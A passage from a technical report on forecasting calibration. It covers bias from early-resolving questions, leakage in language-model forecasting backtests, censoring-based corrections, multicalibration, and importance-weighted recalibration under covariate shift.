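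Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to each of 1,000 unrelated questions of this form. All of them open on the same day and run for ten years, and her 30% is exactly right. Suppose also that the yearly risk is constant, at about 3.5% for any event that has not yet happened. After t years, the expected number of resolved questions is

1,000 × (1 − 0.7^(t/10))

and before the deadline every one of them has resolved yes.

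| Years since opening | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Share of yes among resolved | Share of open questions that will end in yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 0 | 100% | 27% |
| 3 | 101 | 0 | 100% | 22% |
| 9 | 275 | 0 | 100% | 4% |
| 10 | 300 | 700 | 30% | none open |

After three years, she appears to be wrong by 70 percentage points. At ten years, 700 questions resolve no at once, and the apparent error disappears.

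On a platform that keeps adding questions, the gap shrinks but doesn't close. If the platform opens 1,000 such questions at the start of every year, then after twelve years three batches have fully resolved and the other nine have so far produced only yes answers. Her 30% forecasts then appear to come true 53% of the time. The direction of the error depends on the wording. If the platform had asked whether the event would fail to happen, her correct forecasts would have been 70%, and every early resolution would have been a no.

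In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events. The forecasts looked too low at every check until the last deadline had passed. Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved Metaculus events from August 2024, of which only 35 had deadlines that had not yet passed. Including those 35 raised the frequency of yes answers for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. The shift is modest, but it comes from under 2% of the events. According to Lehmann, Metaculus corrects for the effect in its public track record.

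### Three ways for outcomes to be missing

Statisticians sort missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. The scheme goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), where he asked when an analyst may ignore the process that made the data incomplete. For forecasts, the features X are always available and only the outcome Y can be missing. Let R be 1 if the question has resolved by the time of scoring and 0 if it hasn't.

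| Outcomes are missing | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | P(R = 1 given X and Y) is the same for every question | Auditors search 200 of 10,000 patches, picked by lot |
| At random | P(R = 1 given X and Y) depends only on X | Long questions resolve less often, but at each horizon yes and no are equally likely to be in the record |
| Not at random | P(R = 1 given X and Y) still depends on Y | The ten-year questions, scored after three years |

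The names are misleading, since data "missing at random" can be missing in a very systematic way. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains that only "missing completely at random" requires every case to have the same chance of being missing.

Bayes' rule shows what this means for carrying calibration over:

P(Y = 1 | X, R = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X) × P(R = 1 | X, Y = 1) / P(R = 1 | X)

If outcomes are missing at random, the last two terms cancel. The answer is then yes as often for resolved questions as for open ones with the same features. This is the covariate shift condition, with resolved questions as the source and open ones as the target.

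Three years into the example, the terms don't cancel. By then, 101 of the 300 eventual yes answers have arrived and none of the no answers have, so the formula gives 0.30 × 0.338 / 0.101 = 1. The probability of yes is 100% among the resolved questions and 22% among the open ones, although their features are identical. The covariate shift assumption therefore fails, and recording more detail about topic or data sources would not restore it.

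### Dillon's AI questions

The forecaster Charles Dillon encountered this problem with Metaculus's questions on artificial intelligence. Of the 259 he collected, 41 were about the date of an event. Seven of those had resolved, six of them earlier than the community had predicted, including five before the date by which the community had given the event a 25% chance. Most of the 41 had long horizons, so the first to resolve were bound to be mostly events that happened earlier than predicted. The seven results therefore don't by themselves show that AI was progressing faster than forecasters expected.

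Dillon got round this by using all 41. A forecast of a date implies a probability that the event will have happened by any given day, including the day of the study, when he could check whether it had.

| Community's probability that the event would have happened by then | Questions | Happened |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

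For the first three rows, the community's probabilities imply at least 5.75 events, and four happened. If anything, the community expected progress too soon, which is the opposite of what the seven resolved questions suggested. Dillon put little weight on this because the sample was small and comments on one question in the top row suggested that it should already have resolved. The bottom row is hard to interpret because probabilities under 25% on 30 questions could imply anything from almost no events to more than seven.

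He also examined 41 resolved yes-or-no questions about whether a development would occur by a set date, all with horizons under a year. The median forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would occur, but only 11 did. Early resolution can't explain that shortfall, since it would have added yes answers. In 2023, Metaculus reported that too few questions had resolved since Dillon's study to tell whether his conclusions had changed.

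### Backtests that give the answer away

In a *backtest*, a model answers questions whose outcomes are already known, while researchers try to restrict it to what people knew at some earlier date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to someone questioned by a time traveller. If a traveller from 2035 asks whether we will find alien life before 2040, and can already grade the reply, the answer must be yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2040.

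Their other example is the opposite case. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" was a reasonable question in 2021. But a model that knows it is taking a test in 2025 can answer no without knowing anything about her health, because nobody could have confirmed a yes before 2026, when she would have turned 100.

Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. They found that at least 3.8% of questions in a 2024 benchmark by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early, including one on whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. In a 2025 benchmark by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of questions were trivial for anyone who knew the questions had resolved by August 2024. Paleka and colleagues do not claim to prove that models exploited this leakage, and they note that it might not change how the models rank.

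A model could also pick up the pattern from training, without knowing that it is in a backtest. If developers train it on the ten-year questions after three years, a forecast of f on every question has an expected squared error, per question asked, of

0.101 × (1 − f)²

which is lowest at f = 100%. The model would learn to say 100% where the right answer is 30%, and its calibration on the resolved questions would look perfect.

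Human forecasters can face a similar incentive. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, describe scoring rules under which forecasts from the first ten days make up a tenth of the score if a question runs for 100 days, but the whole score if it resolves on day ten. When a question can resolve early only as yes, forecasters can raise their expected score by overstating the probability of yes at the start. This biases the forecasts themselves, so choosing better questions to score afterwards won't correct them.

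Questions written from news reports have a different bias, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One question in a benchmark by Dai and colleagues asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask that beforehand, so the wording strongly suggests that the answer is yes. To measure how much such wording reveals, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions of this kind, without giving it any news. It chose the correct answer from four options up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market site, the same approach reached only 55% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

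Answers can also leak through the information a model can access. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and searched for pages dated before each question opened. Google's date filter let through at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo's did for 55%. Some of the pages had been updated since, and others had a sidebar of recent headlines. One question asked whether there would be a war between the United States and Iran by 2024. A timeline of conflict between the two countries revealed that the answer was no, because it ran to 2025 without mentioning a war.

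On 93 questions for which Google had revealed the answer, strongly leaking pages more than halved a model's Brier score, from 0.242 with only clean pages to 0.108. Its score with clean pages was about the same as with no search. The same model had judged which pages leaked, so its errors in judging leaks and in forecasting may be related, although its judgements mostly agreed with those of human annotators.

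A model without a search tool may still have seen the outcome in training. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports substantial leakage in 2,769 forecasts, both with ordinary prompting and with unfiltered search, and *OracleProto* (2026) warns that a model may have information from after its published training cutoff. Even a partial leak can make a forecast score much better. If a model would have forecast 40% without the leak and the leak raises that to 70%, the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09 when the answer is yes.

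A common check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) made a similar comparison for five leading models, but used only questions that resolved after the cutoffs, so the outcomes could not have been in the training data. Four of the five models still scored better on the older questions, which the check would treat as leakage. Models legitimately know more about the months near their cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot distinguish this advantage from memorised outcomes, however many questions are used. When they added outside reference points, such as a comparable model known to be free of leakage, they found a sign of leakage in one model, GPT-5.5.

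Any part of a model's score that comes from leaked answers won't carry over to questions that nobody has answered, because those questions have no known answer to leak.

### What the remedies assume

The simplest remedy is to score a question only if every possible answer could be known by now. Paleka and colleagues recommend this for backtests, and Lehmann for records of human forecasts. This means dropping every question whose deadline has not passed, including those that have already resolved. ForecastBench's dataset questions avoid the problem because Karger and colleagues score them on fixed dates, whatever happens in the meantime.

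The filter makes the outcomes missing at random, given the deadline, but three years into the example it discards all 101 resolved questions and leaves nothing to score. It also assumes that someone resolves questions once they fall due. The author of many of the AI questions told Dillon that he would resolve as many as 40 overdue ones within weeks, but eighteen months later he hadn't. If a no is easier to forget than a yes, the bias returns. Applying the result to open questions also requires assuming that questions with earlier deadlines resemble those with later ones.

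Survival analysis also uses the open questions. Medical statisticians use it for patients who are still alive when a study ends. It treats each open question as *censored*, meaning that the event has not happened so far and its eventual date is unknown. If the risk is constant, a 30% forecast for ten years implies 10.1% for the first three. After three years, 101 of the 1,000 events have happened, which matches the forecast.

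This works only if one knows how the forecaster spread the risk over time. Lehmann's example is the US Geological Survey's 2008 forecast of earthquake probabilities for California over the next 30 years. In 2019, earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, where the survey had put the chance of one above 6.7 at less than 10%. If the risk is constant, that implies a chance of less than 4% for the first eleven years. To judge the forecast, one would have to count all the areas with similar forecasts and no earthquake so far. Lehmann would rather have forecasters state a probability for each year, which removes the need to assume constant risk.

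Another method, *inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting*, reweights the questions whose outcomes are known. Let G(t) be the probability that a question has been open to observation for more than t years. A question whose event happened at time t gets the weight 1/G(t), and a question that ran its full ten years without the event gets the weight 1/G(10). The method is related to density-ratio weighting, since it uses the observed questions to represent those that are still open.

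Suppose that 1,000 of the 30% questions opened three years ago and another 1,000 opened eleven years ago. Then 401 have resolved yes and 700 no, so the raw share of yes is 36%. Both groups contributed the 202 events from the first three years, which get a weight of 1. Only the older group could contribute the 199 later events and the 700 no answers, so each of those counts double. The weighted share is

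(202 + 2 × 199) / (202 + 2 × 199 + 2 × 700) = 600 / 2,000 = 30%

as it should be. The calculation assumes that older and newer questions carry the same risk, and it needs some questions that were open for the full ten years. Without the older group, G(10) is zero and the weight is undefined. Worst-case bounds remain available, but after three years they allow any share of yes from 10% to 100%.

Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, found that the corrective weights can also fail when the features reveal when a question opened. An analyst who estimates G from those features can predict exactly which questions are still within their window, so G is either 1 or 0 and the weights disappear. The score then again favours forecasters who call the event certain on every question whose deadline has not passed. In one of their simulations, forecasts trained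 after dropping the censored cases scored better than the true probabilities.

The same thing probably happened with real data on music-streaming cancellations. When Kvamme and Borgan scored methods using the standard weights, one that dropped censored customers, and so overestimated cancellations, beat a proper survival method. The survival method did better on the "administrative" Brier score they propose, which is another form of the deadline filter because it counts only cases whose observation window has closed.

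None of these remedies helps with questions that never come due. The deadline filter leaves no questions to score. Weighting fails because G is zero. Nobody has observed a question about nuclear war before 2097 for its full 71 years, and the years so far without a nuclear war are evidence only about the risk in those years. Other unresolvable questions, such as whether a blocked software patch would have caused an outage, have no event to wait for.

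## Which kind of calibration survives a change of questions

In the invented example, the forecaster who says 70% to everything and her colleague who says 80% to kind A and 40% to kind B have equally good calibration records. Only the colleague stays calibrated when the mix of A and B changes, because only the colleague is conditionally calibrated. Write π(x) for the true probability of yes for a question with features x. Then the two conditions are

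marginal calibration: P(Y = 1 | f(X) = a) = a for every forecast a

conditional calibration: f(x) = π(x) for every x

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) uses "marginal" for plain calibration, as this report does, but some statisticians use "marginal calibration" for a weaker condition, that the average forecast equals the overall share of yes answers. Suppose 70% of questions resolve yes, and a forecaster gives 90% to a random half of them and 50% to the rest. Her forecasts average 70%, so she meets the weaker condition, but she isn't calibrated in the plain sense, because only about 70% of the questions she put at 90% resolve yes.

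### Changing the mix

Let S be the source and T the target. Suppose the forecaster is conditionally calibrated on the source, and that covariate shift and overlap both hold. By overlap, any x that occurs in the target also occurs in the source, so f(x) = π_S(x). By covariate shift, π_S(x) = π_T(x), so f(x) = π_T(x). This holds for every kind of question in the target, so she is conditionally calibrated there too. She is also marginally calibrated there, because the share of yes answers among target questions with forecast a is the average of π_T(x) over those questions, and each of these probabilities equals a. If only some kinds of target question occur in the source, the proof covers only those kinds.

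The proof breaks down for marginal calibration because the share of yes answers at a given forecast is a weighted average over kinds of question:

P_S(Y = 1 | f = a) = Σ P_S(x | f = a) × π(x)

In the target, π(x) stays the same but the weights become P_T(x | f = a). The flat 70% forecast was exactly right for a mix of 75% A and 25% B. With 10% A and 90% B, it comes true 44% of the time:

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.44

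Her Brier score goes from 0.21 to 0.31, worse than if she always said 50%. The colleague's score also gets worse, from 0.18 to 0.23, because B questions are harder to predict, but the colleague stays calibrated. Under these assumptions, conditional calibration carries over even if accuracy falls.

Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, produced a similar failure with artificial data. They trained a small neural network and recalibrated it on source data. Of the source cases to which it then gave a probability of 70% to 80%, between 70% and 80% were positive. Nearly all such cases in the target data were positive, although features and outcomes were related in the same way in both sets. They note that a network that had learned the true relationship would have been calibrated on both. Recalibrating with source data could even do worse on the target than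 not recalibrating.

Marginal calibration does survive shifts that change how often a forecaster gives each forecast but not the mix of questions that receive it. Suppose the first forecaster also says 20% to two more kinds of question, D and E, which are equally common and come true 10% and 30% of the time. In the source, half of her forecasts are 70% and half are 20%. In the target, only a tenth are 70%, but A is still three times as common as B, and D is still as common as E. The overall share of yes answers falls from 45% to 25%, yet her 70% forecasts still come true 70% of the time and her 20% forecasts 20% of the time, even though she is no better at telling A from B than before.

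The density ratio gives the general rule. Let w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x), which says how much more common a kind of question is in the target than in the source. If a forecaster is marginally calibrated on the source, then under covariate shift with overlap

P_T(Y = 1 | f = a) = a + Cov_S(w, π | f = a) / E_S(w | f = a)

The covariance is zero if w doesn't vary among the questions that received forecast a, as with D and E. It is also zero if π doesn't vary among them, as with a conditionally calibrated forecaster. In the 10% and 90% example, w is about 0.13 for A and 3.6 for B, so the shift gives more weight to the questions less likely to come true, and the extra term is −0.26.

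An analyst can check part of this without knowing the outcomes of the open questions. If the 70% forecasts on open questions have the same mix of topics, horizons and other relevant features as the 70% forecasts in the record, assuming covariate shift is enough for calibration at 70% to carry over.

### The argument from conditional calibration

Someone who wants to rely on a forecaster's record might reason as follows:

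1. For every kind of question in the record, her forecast equals the true probability of yes.
2. Each kind of question is as likely to come true in the target as in the record.
3. Every kind of question in the target also occurs in the record.
4. She forecasts the target questions by the same method.
5. Therefore she is calibrated on the target.

The proof above shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. The requirement that she use the same method is easy to overlook, and it may fail, because a person may well take more care over questions that somebody will score. The assumption of equal probabilities fails for the ten-year questions that can resolve early only as yes, and overlap fails for kinds of question that never resolve. Even if these assumptions all held, the claim that she is right about every kind of question would still need support, and it is hard to see how a track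 record could provide it.

Gupta and colleagues describe a result by the statistician Rina Foygel Barber, which builds on work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues. It applies to any method that uses a record to produce an interval for a new question, where the interval contains the true probability π(x) 95% of the time, whatever the distribution of questions and answers. If the features are so detailed that no two questions share them exactly, the interval must also contain the outcome, 0 or 1, 95% of the time.

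Comparing two worlds shows informally why. In one, every question is a fair coin toss. In the other, every answer was fixed in advance, half yes and half no, with no pattern in the features. Since each set of features comes with a single outcome, the records from the two worlds look alike, and the method's intervals have to work in both. In the second world the true probability is always 0 or 1. So even if every true probability is 50%, a 95% interval has to stretch from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time, and a longer record doesn't narrow it.

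The result doesn't apply when a few kinds of question recur, as A and B do. With thousands of outcomes for each, anyone could see that 70% is wrong for both. But each yes-or-no feature used to sort questions doubles the number of kinds. Ten features give 1,024 kinds, and the 2,337 resolved Metaculus questions in Grilo's data would supply about two of each even if they were spread evenly. An analyst can learn more from these data by assuming that similar questions have similar probabilities, but then the guarantee depends on that assumption as well as on the record.

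Gupta and colleagues avoid the problem by seeking a weaker guarantee. Without assumptions about the distribution, one can guarantee approximate calibration for forecasts that sort questions into a limited number of groups, for example by rounding to the nearest ten per cent. They also prove that no such guarantee is possible for common recalibration methods whose output varies continuously, such as Platt scaling and temperature scaling. The guarantee for grouped forecasts is of marginal calibration, which depends on the mix of questions.

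A forecaster could also be conditionally calibrated on features that leave out something important. Suppose kind A is really half scheduled events, which happen 95% of the time, and half unscheduled ones, which happen 65% of the time. Nobody recorded the distinction, so the colleague's 80% is correct given the recorded features. If only a fifth of the A questions in the target are about scheduled events, then

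0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.71

and the colleague is nine points too high. The features now have a different relationship to the outcome, so the shift is no longer a covariate shift. Recording more features would make the assumption of equal probabilities more believable. It would also leave fewer resolved questions of each kind and make it likelier that the target contains kinds the record lacks. If one records enough detail, every question is unique.

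### Calibration on many groups at once

*Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 in work on algorithmic fairness, falls between marginal and conditional calibration. It requires a forecaster to be calibrated on every group in a large collection, and the groups may overlap:

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = a, X in G) = a for every forecast a and every group G

In practice one allows a small error. The groups might be questions about AI, questions with horizons over a year, and long-horizon questions that use official statistics. The flat 70% forecaster fails if A is one of the groups. If each group contained only one kind of question, the condition would be conditional calibration.

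Groups of questions are hard to correct one at a time when they overlap. If forecasts are too low on AI questions and too high on long ones, raising every AI forecast makes the long AI forecasts worse. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) describes a simple solution for a fixed list of groups, which is to calibrate separately on each combination of groups a question can belong to. But ten groups can produce 1,024 combinations.

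The usual algorithm, MCBoost, starts from existing forecasts and uses the resolved questions to search for the group on which those forecasts are most wrong. It adjusts the forecasts for that group, then repeats the search until no remaining error exceeds a set tolerance.

This takes far less data than collecting resolved questions for every combination of features. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives an algorithm whose required number of resolved questions grows with the inverse cube of the permitted error, the best possible rate. Halving the error takes about eight times as many questions, compared with about 128 times under the bound for the original 2018 algorithm. The number of groups matters much less, since a related 2026 bound by Noarov and Roth grows only with its logarithm. Ignoring constants, which could be large, an error of ten points takes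 1,000 questions and an error of five points takes 8,000. The same paper shows that measuring how far an existing forecaster is from multicalibration can be computationally harder than producing a multicalibrated forecast from scratch.

### Universal adaptability

In 2022, Kim, Kern and colleagues, in *Universal adaptability*, showed that multicalibration on one population can yield accurate estimates for others that the analyst has not yet seen. The main step is short. Under covariate shift with overlap,

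E_T[Y − f(X)] = E_S[w(X) × (Y − f(X))]

The left side is the average error on the target, and the right side is a weighted average of errors on the source. If the forecasts are nearly unbiased under every weighting in a collection that includes w, then they are nearly unbiased on the target. For example, if the target contains only AI questions, w is zero for all other questions.

Kim and colleagues compare this with the standard approach, in which the analyst estimates w for each new target and reweights the source data. They prove that the error of the multicalibrated forecasts is at most the error of the best reweighting in the collection, plus the tolerance α, plus a term for how badly the collection approximates the true w. If the collection contains the true w, the error is at most about α. The analyst has to choose the collection in advance but doesn't need to know which of its shifts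 will occur.

The method was tested on two American health surveys. The source survey had 20,050 adults, of whom 27.7% died within 15 years. In the target survey, 17.6% did, partly because the share of people aged 75 and over was about half that in the source survey. Using the source average would overstate the target survey's mortality by 10.1 percentage points. Standard reweighting reduced the error to 2.4 points, an ordinary prediction model to 1.1 and a multicalibrated version of the same model to 0.5. The multicalibrated model was not the most accurate for every subgroup. Among people aged 18 to 24, it estimated a rate of 4.0% when the true rate was 2.2%, while reweighting was almost exactly right.

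The guarantee covers any shift whose density ratio is in the collection, but it is weaker for some shifts than for others. Ye and Li (2026) show in *Multicalibration Boosting* that the error bound for a target consisting of a single group is the tolerance α divided by that group's share of the source. In Grilo's data, AI questions were 2.1% of the resolved questions and 5.0% of the rest. Suppose forecasts on the resolved questions satisfy a tolerance of one percentage point, both for AI questions and for all questions together, and topic is the only relevant feature that shifts. The average forecast could then be off by at most 2.4 points for a target with 5% AI questions. For a target made up entirely of AI questions, the limit is 48 points, which guarantees very little. There is no bound for a group absent from the source, because its share is zero.

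The theorem also covers only the average forecast, not each forecast separately. Kim and colleagues use a weaker form of multicalibration, often called *multiaccuracy*, which requires only that forecasts be right on average within each group. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to give each A question 90% or 70%, and gives every B question 40%, is right on average for any mix of A and B, but neither the 90% nor the 70% is calibrated. Ye and Li prove a version that carries calibration at each forecast level to the target. It requires the source forecasts to pass the test for every combination of a weighting and a range of forecasts, so the guarantee is weak for rarely used forecasts, as it is for rare groups.

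### Choosing the groups

*HappyMap* (2023) extended Kim and colleagues' result from averages to predictions and uncertainty estimates on unseen targets, and *Multi-CATE* (2024) applied the idea to treatment effects. All of this work depends on choosing a collection that contains, or at least approximates, the relevant shifts.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues estimated voting rates under artificially exaggerated shifts between two sets of survey respondents, and the accuracy depended on how they searched for errors. With a form of linear regression, the forecasts stayed fairly accurate under all the shifts they tried, while with decision trees they did well on shifts that a tree had generated but had considerable errors on the others. But in Ye and Li's simulations with strongly nonlinear groups, trees reduced bias much more than linear methods did. Ye and Li suggest matching the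 method to the expected shifts, and using a flexible method such as trees when little is known about them.

Even a flexible method cannot correct for a feature that nobody recorded. When Ye and Li hid group membership from the algorithm, every version they tried, including trees, left the bias between groups almost unchanged. They also found that splitting the data into many small cells could slightly increase the overall error. Kim and colleagues say that multicalibration involves no trade-off with accuracy, since perfect forecasts are multicalibrated. The two claims are compatible because, with finite data, some of the corrections fit noise.

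Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, drops the assumption that each kind of question comes true equally often in both sets. His theory is about the share of wrong yes-or-no answers, not about calibration. It starts from a collection of candidate rules, each of which answers yes or no from a question's features. On the target, a predictor should disagree with each rule about as rarely as that rule was wrong on the source, or even less often. An analyst can check this using resolved source questions and the features of target questions. If the condition holds up to an excess of ε, then

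share of wrong answers on the target ≤ ε + λ

where λ is the smallest total that any one rule achieves when one adds its error rates on the source and the target. If some rule is wrong on 10% of the source and 15% of the target, λ is at most 25%, and with ε at one point the predictor is wrong on at most 26% of the target. But λ depends on the target's answers, and Stavropoulos notes that one generally cannot estimate it without them. For questions that never resolve, an analyst would have to assume a value.

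## Reweighting resolved questions to resemble the target

Multicalibration prepares a forecaster for a collection of possible shifts. An analyst who has the target questions, but not their answers, can instead adjust for that one target with *importance weighting*. This method counts a resolved question more heavily if its kind is more common in the target than in the record, and less heavily if it is rarer.

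Let ℓ be anything one can compute from a question's forecast and outcome, such as the squared error or the outcome itself. Its average over the target is

E_T[ℓ] = Σ P_T(x) × E[ℓ | x]

Multiplying and dividing each term by P_S(x) gives

E_T[ℓ] = Σ P_S(x) × w(x) × E[ℓ | x] = E_S[w(X) × ℓ]

where w is the density ratio, as before. Covariate shift makes E[ℓ | x] the same in both sets, and overlap ensures that P_S(x) is never zero where the target has questions. The right-hand side contains no target outcomes, which makes the method attractive for questions that will never resolve.

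Suppose the flat 70% forecaster's record holds 1,000 resolved questions: 750 of kind A, of which 600 came true, and 250 of kind B, of which 100 came true. For the target of 10% A and 90% B, the weights are 0.133 and 3.6, and the weighted share of yes answers is

(600 × 0.133 + 100 × 3.6) / (750 × 0.133 + 250 × 3.6) = 440 / 1,000 = 44%

which is the correct frequency for the target. The analyst can now replace the 70% with 44%. The new forecast is calibrated on the target, but it is still the same for A and B.

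The correction costs precision, because most of the weight falls on the 250 B questions. The usual measure of the cost is the *effective sample size*:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / (750 × 0.133² + 250 × 3.6²), or about 307. The 44% estimate is therefore about as uncertain as one from 307 questions drawn directly from the target. Its standard error is 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 questions drawn directly from the target.

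### Estimating the weights with a classifier

Counting works when there are two kinds of question. Real questions have topics, dates and wording, and few are exactly alike. The common solution is to pool the resolved and open questions, hide the outcomes, and train a classifier to tell which set each question came from. If c(x) is the classifier's probability that a question with features x came from the target, then Bayes' rule gives

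w(x) = (n_S / n_T) × c(x) / (1 − c(x))

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target questions in the pool. With 1,000 of each, the pool contains 250 resolved and 900 open B questions. A good classifier gives a B question a probability of 900 / 1,150 = 78% of being open, and the odds 0.78 / 0.22 return the weight of 3.6.

*KMM-CP* (2026) warns that weights obtained from a classifier are sensitive to the classifier's own calibration. The analyst therefore needs a calibrated classifier, but she can check its calibration because she knows which set each question came from.

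### Weighted temperature scaling

The weights can also adjust a whole range of forecasts at once. *Temperature scaling* does this with a single number, T, and the ordinary version has three steps:

1. Convert each forecast to log-odds, ln(f / (1 − f)).
2. Divide the log-odds by T and convert the result back to a probability. A T above 1 pulls forecasts toward 50%, and a T below 1 pushes them away from it.
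3. Choose the T that gives the lowest average log loss on resolved questions. The log loss is −ln f if the answer is yes and −ln(1 − f) if it is no.

The weighted version changes only the last step, by multiplying each question's loss by w(x) before averaging.

Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to easy questions that come true 95% of the time and to hard ones that come true 70% of the time. Easy questions make up 80% of her resolved record, so her 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time, and ordinary temperature scaling doesn't change them (T = 1). Only 20% of the target questions are easy, so her 90% forecasts there would come true 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 75% of the time. Weighting the easy resolved questions by 0.25 and the hard ones by 4 matches the record to the target's mix. The best T is then 2, which halves the log-odds from 2.20 to 1.10 and lowers the 90% forecasts to 75%.

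Temperature scaling with a positive T can't move a forecast across 50%, so it can't turn the flat forecaster's 70% into 44%. Platt scaling can make that correction because it adds a constant to the log-odds as well as rescaling them.

### The experiments of 2020

Three papers from 2020 tested weighted calibration, mostly on image classifiers. The classifier's confidence in its chosen label serves as the forecast, and the outcome is whether that label is right.

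Pampari and Ermon ran the cleanest test, because they knew the true weights. They mixed photographs of two kinds of object 1:4 in the source and 4:1 in the target, which makes the weights 4 and 0.25. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, had to estimate their weights. They trained a network on the USPS collection of handwritten digits and applied it to another, MNIST, where it misclassified 47% of the digits. Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, trained classifiers on pictures of household objects in one style, such as clip art, and applied them to pictures in another, such as product photographs. The table gives the expected calibration error on the target.

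| Experiment | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Weighted version | Using target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pampari and Ermon, known weights | 13.4% | 12.4% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Park and colleagues, USPS to MNIST | 42.4% | 36.9% | 7.7% | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues, average of nine transfers | 26.8% | 16.8% | 13.5% | 6.2% |

With the true weights, Pampari and Ermon calibrated their classifier almost as well as they did with labels from the target. Their weights depend on what the photograph shows, which is also what the classifier has to predict. This is harmless for images because the answer is visible in the features. But the features of a forecasting question don't reveal its outcome, so weights that depended on the outcome would violate covariate shift.

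Pampari and Ermon got mixed results when they had to estimate the weights. In twelve transfers between styles of picture, weighted Platt scaling beat the unweighted version eleven times and tied once. Weighted temperature scaling beat its unweighted version only six times, and in five transfers it left the classifier worse calibrated than it was before. They also added noise to the known weights in the artificial test, and with enough noise the weighted method again did worse than no recalibration.

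Weighting also failed on some of Park and colleagues' other transfers. It raised the error from 12.2% under ordinary temperature scaling to 15.9% on the transfer from MNIST to USPS, and from 10.3% to 25.5% on the transfer from MNIST to photographs of house numbers. Park and colleagues therefore also trained a network to represent the images using features that made the two sets hard for a classifier to tell apart. This keeps the weights moderate but may discard information relevant to the answer. Combining weighting with these learned features gave errors of 10.9% and 8.6% on the two transfers. On the transfer in the table, adding the learned features raised the error slightly, to 10.6%.

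When Park and colleagues repeated the procedure on the same data, the weight for a given image varied greatly. They attribute this to the classifier that separates source from target. In the house-number transfer, nearly all source images had weights close to zero, so the result depended on a few images whose weights changed from run to run.

Wang and colleagues tried to stabilise the weights in two ways. They raised each weight to a power between 0 and 1, which shrinks the largest weights most, and they used *control variates*, which are quantities whose true average is known. For example, the true average of the weights is 1, so if the weights in a sample average 1.1, the sample probably contains too many heavily weighted cases, and the method adjusts the estimated calibration error to compensate. Dropping the power would have raised the average error in the table from 13.5% to 14.5%. Dropping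 the control variates would have raised it to 18.6%, which is worse than ordinary temperature scaling. Park and colleagues' method had an average error of 19.8% in the same comparison.

Wang and colleagues choose the power and the temperature together, taking the pair with the lowest estimated calibration error. This is a questionable way to choose the power, because the weights that make the error look smallest may not be the most accurate. It still worked in these tests, including one on text. When they moved classifiers of Amazon reviews between books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, the average error was 16.7% before recalibration, 9.2% with temperature scaling and 5.9% with their method.

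### What the theorem guarantees

The fourth paper from 2020, by Gupta and colleagues, supplies a guarantee. It covers the weighted share of yes answers in groups of forecasts, as in the 44% calculation, but not temperature scaling. One sorts the forecasts into B groups with about the same number of resolved questions in each. Suppose the weights are known exactly and always lie between L and U, with L above zero. Then, with probability at least 1 − α, every group satisfies

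|weighted share of yes − true share in the target| ≤ c × (U / L)² × √(B ln(6B / α) / (2n))

where n is the number of resolved questions and c is a fixed constant. The record also has to be large enough, with n at least c(U / L)² B ln²(6B / α). The theorem assumes nothing else about how features and outcomes are related, beyond covariate shift.

The factor (U / L)² means the guarantee can require a very large sample. In the A and B example, U / L is 3.6 / 0.133 = 27, and its square is 729. The sample size n would have to grow by a factor of 729², or about 530,000, to bring the bound back to its value without a shift. Measured by effective sample size, the actual loss is only a factor of about three, so the bound is extremely loose here.

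Gupta and colleagues prove a weaker result for estimated weights. If the largest error in any weight shrinks to zero as the analyst collects more questions without answers, the calibration error also shrinks to zero as the record grows. This result gives no error bound for a record of a given size. It also depends on estimating the weights accurately, which is hard when they can be arbitrarily large. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the weights are either bounded or known exactly.

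Gupta and colleagues also ran a small simulation with estimated weights. The expected calibration error on the target was 2.3% before recalibration, 4.7% after recalibration without weights and 1.7% after recalibration with them. Weighting helped even though the theorem for known weights does not strictly apply, because the true weights range from 0 to 8 and L is therefore zero.

### Failures with overlap intact

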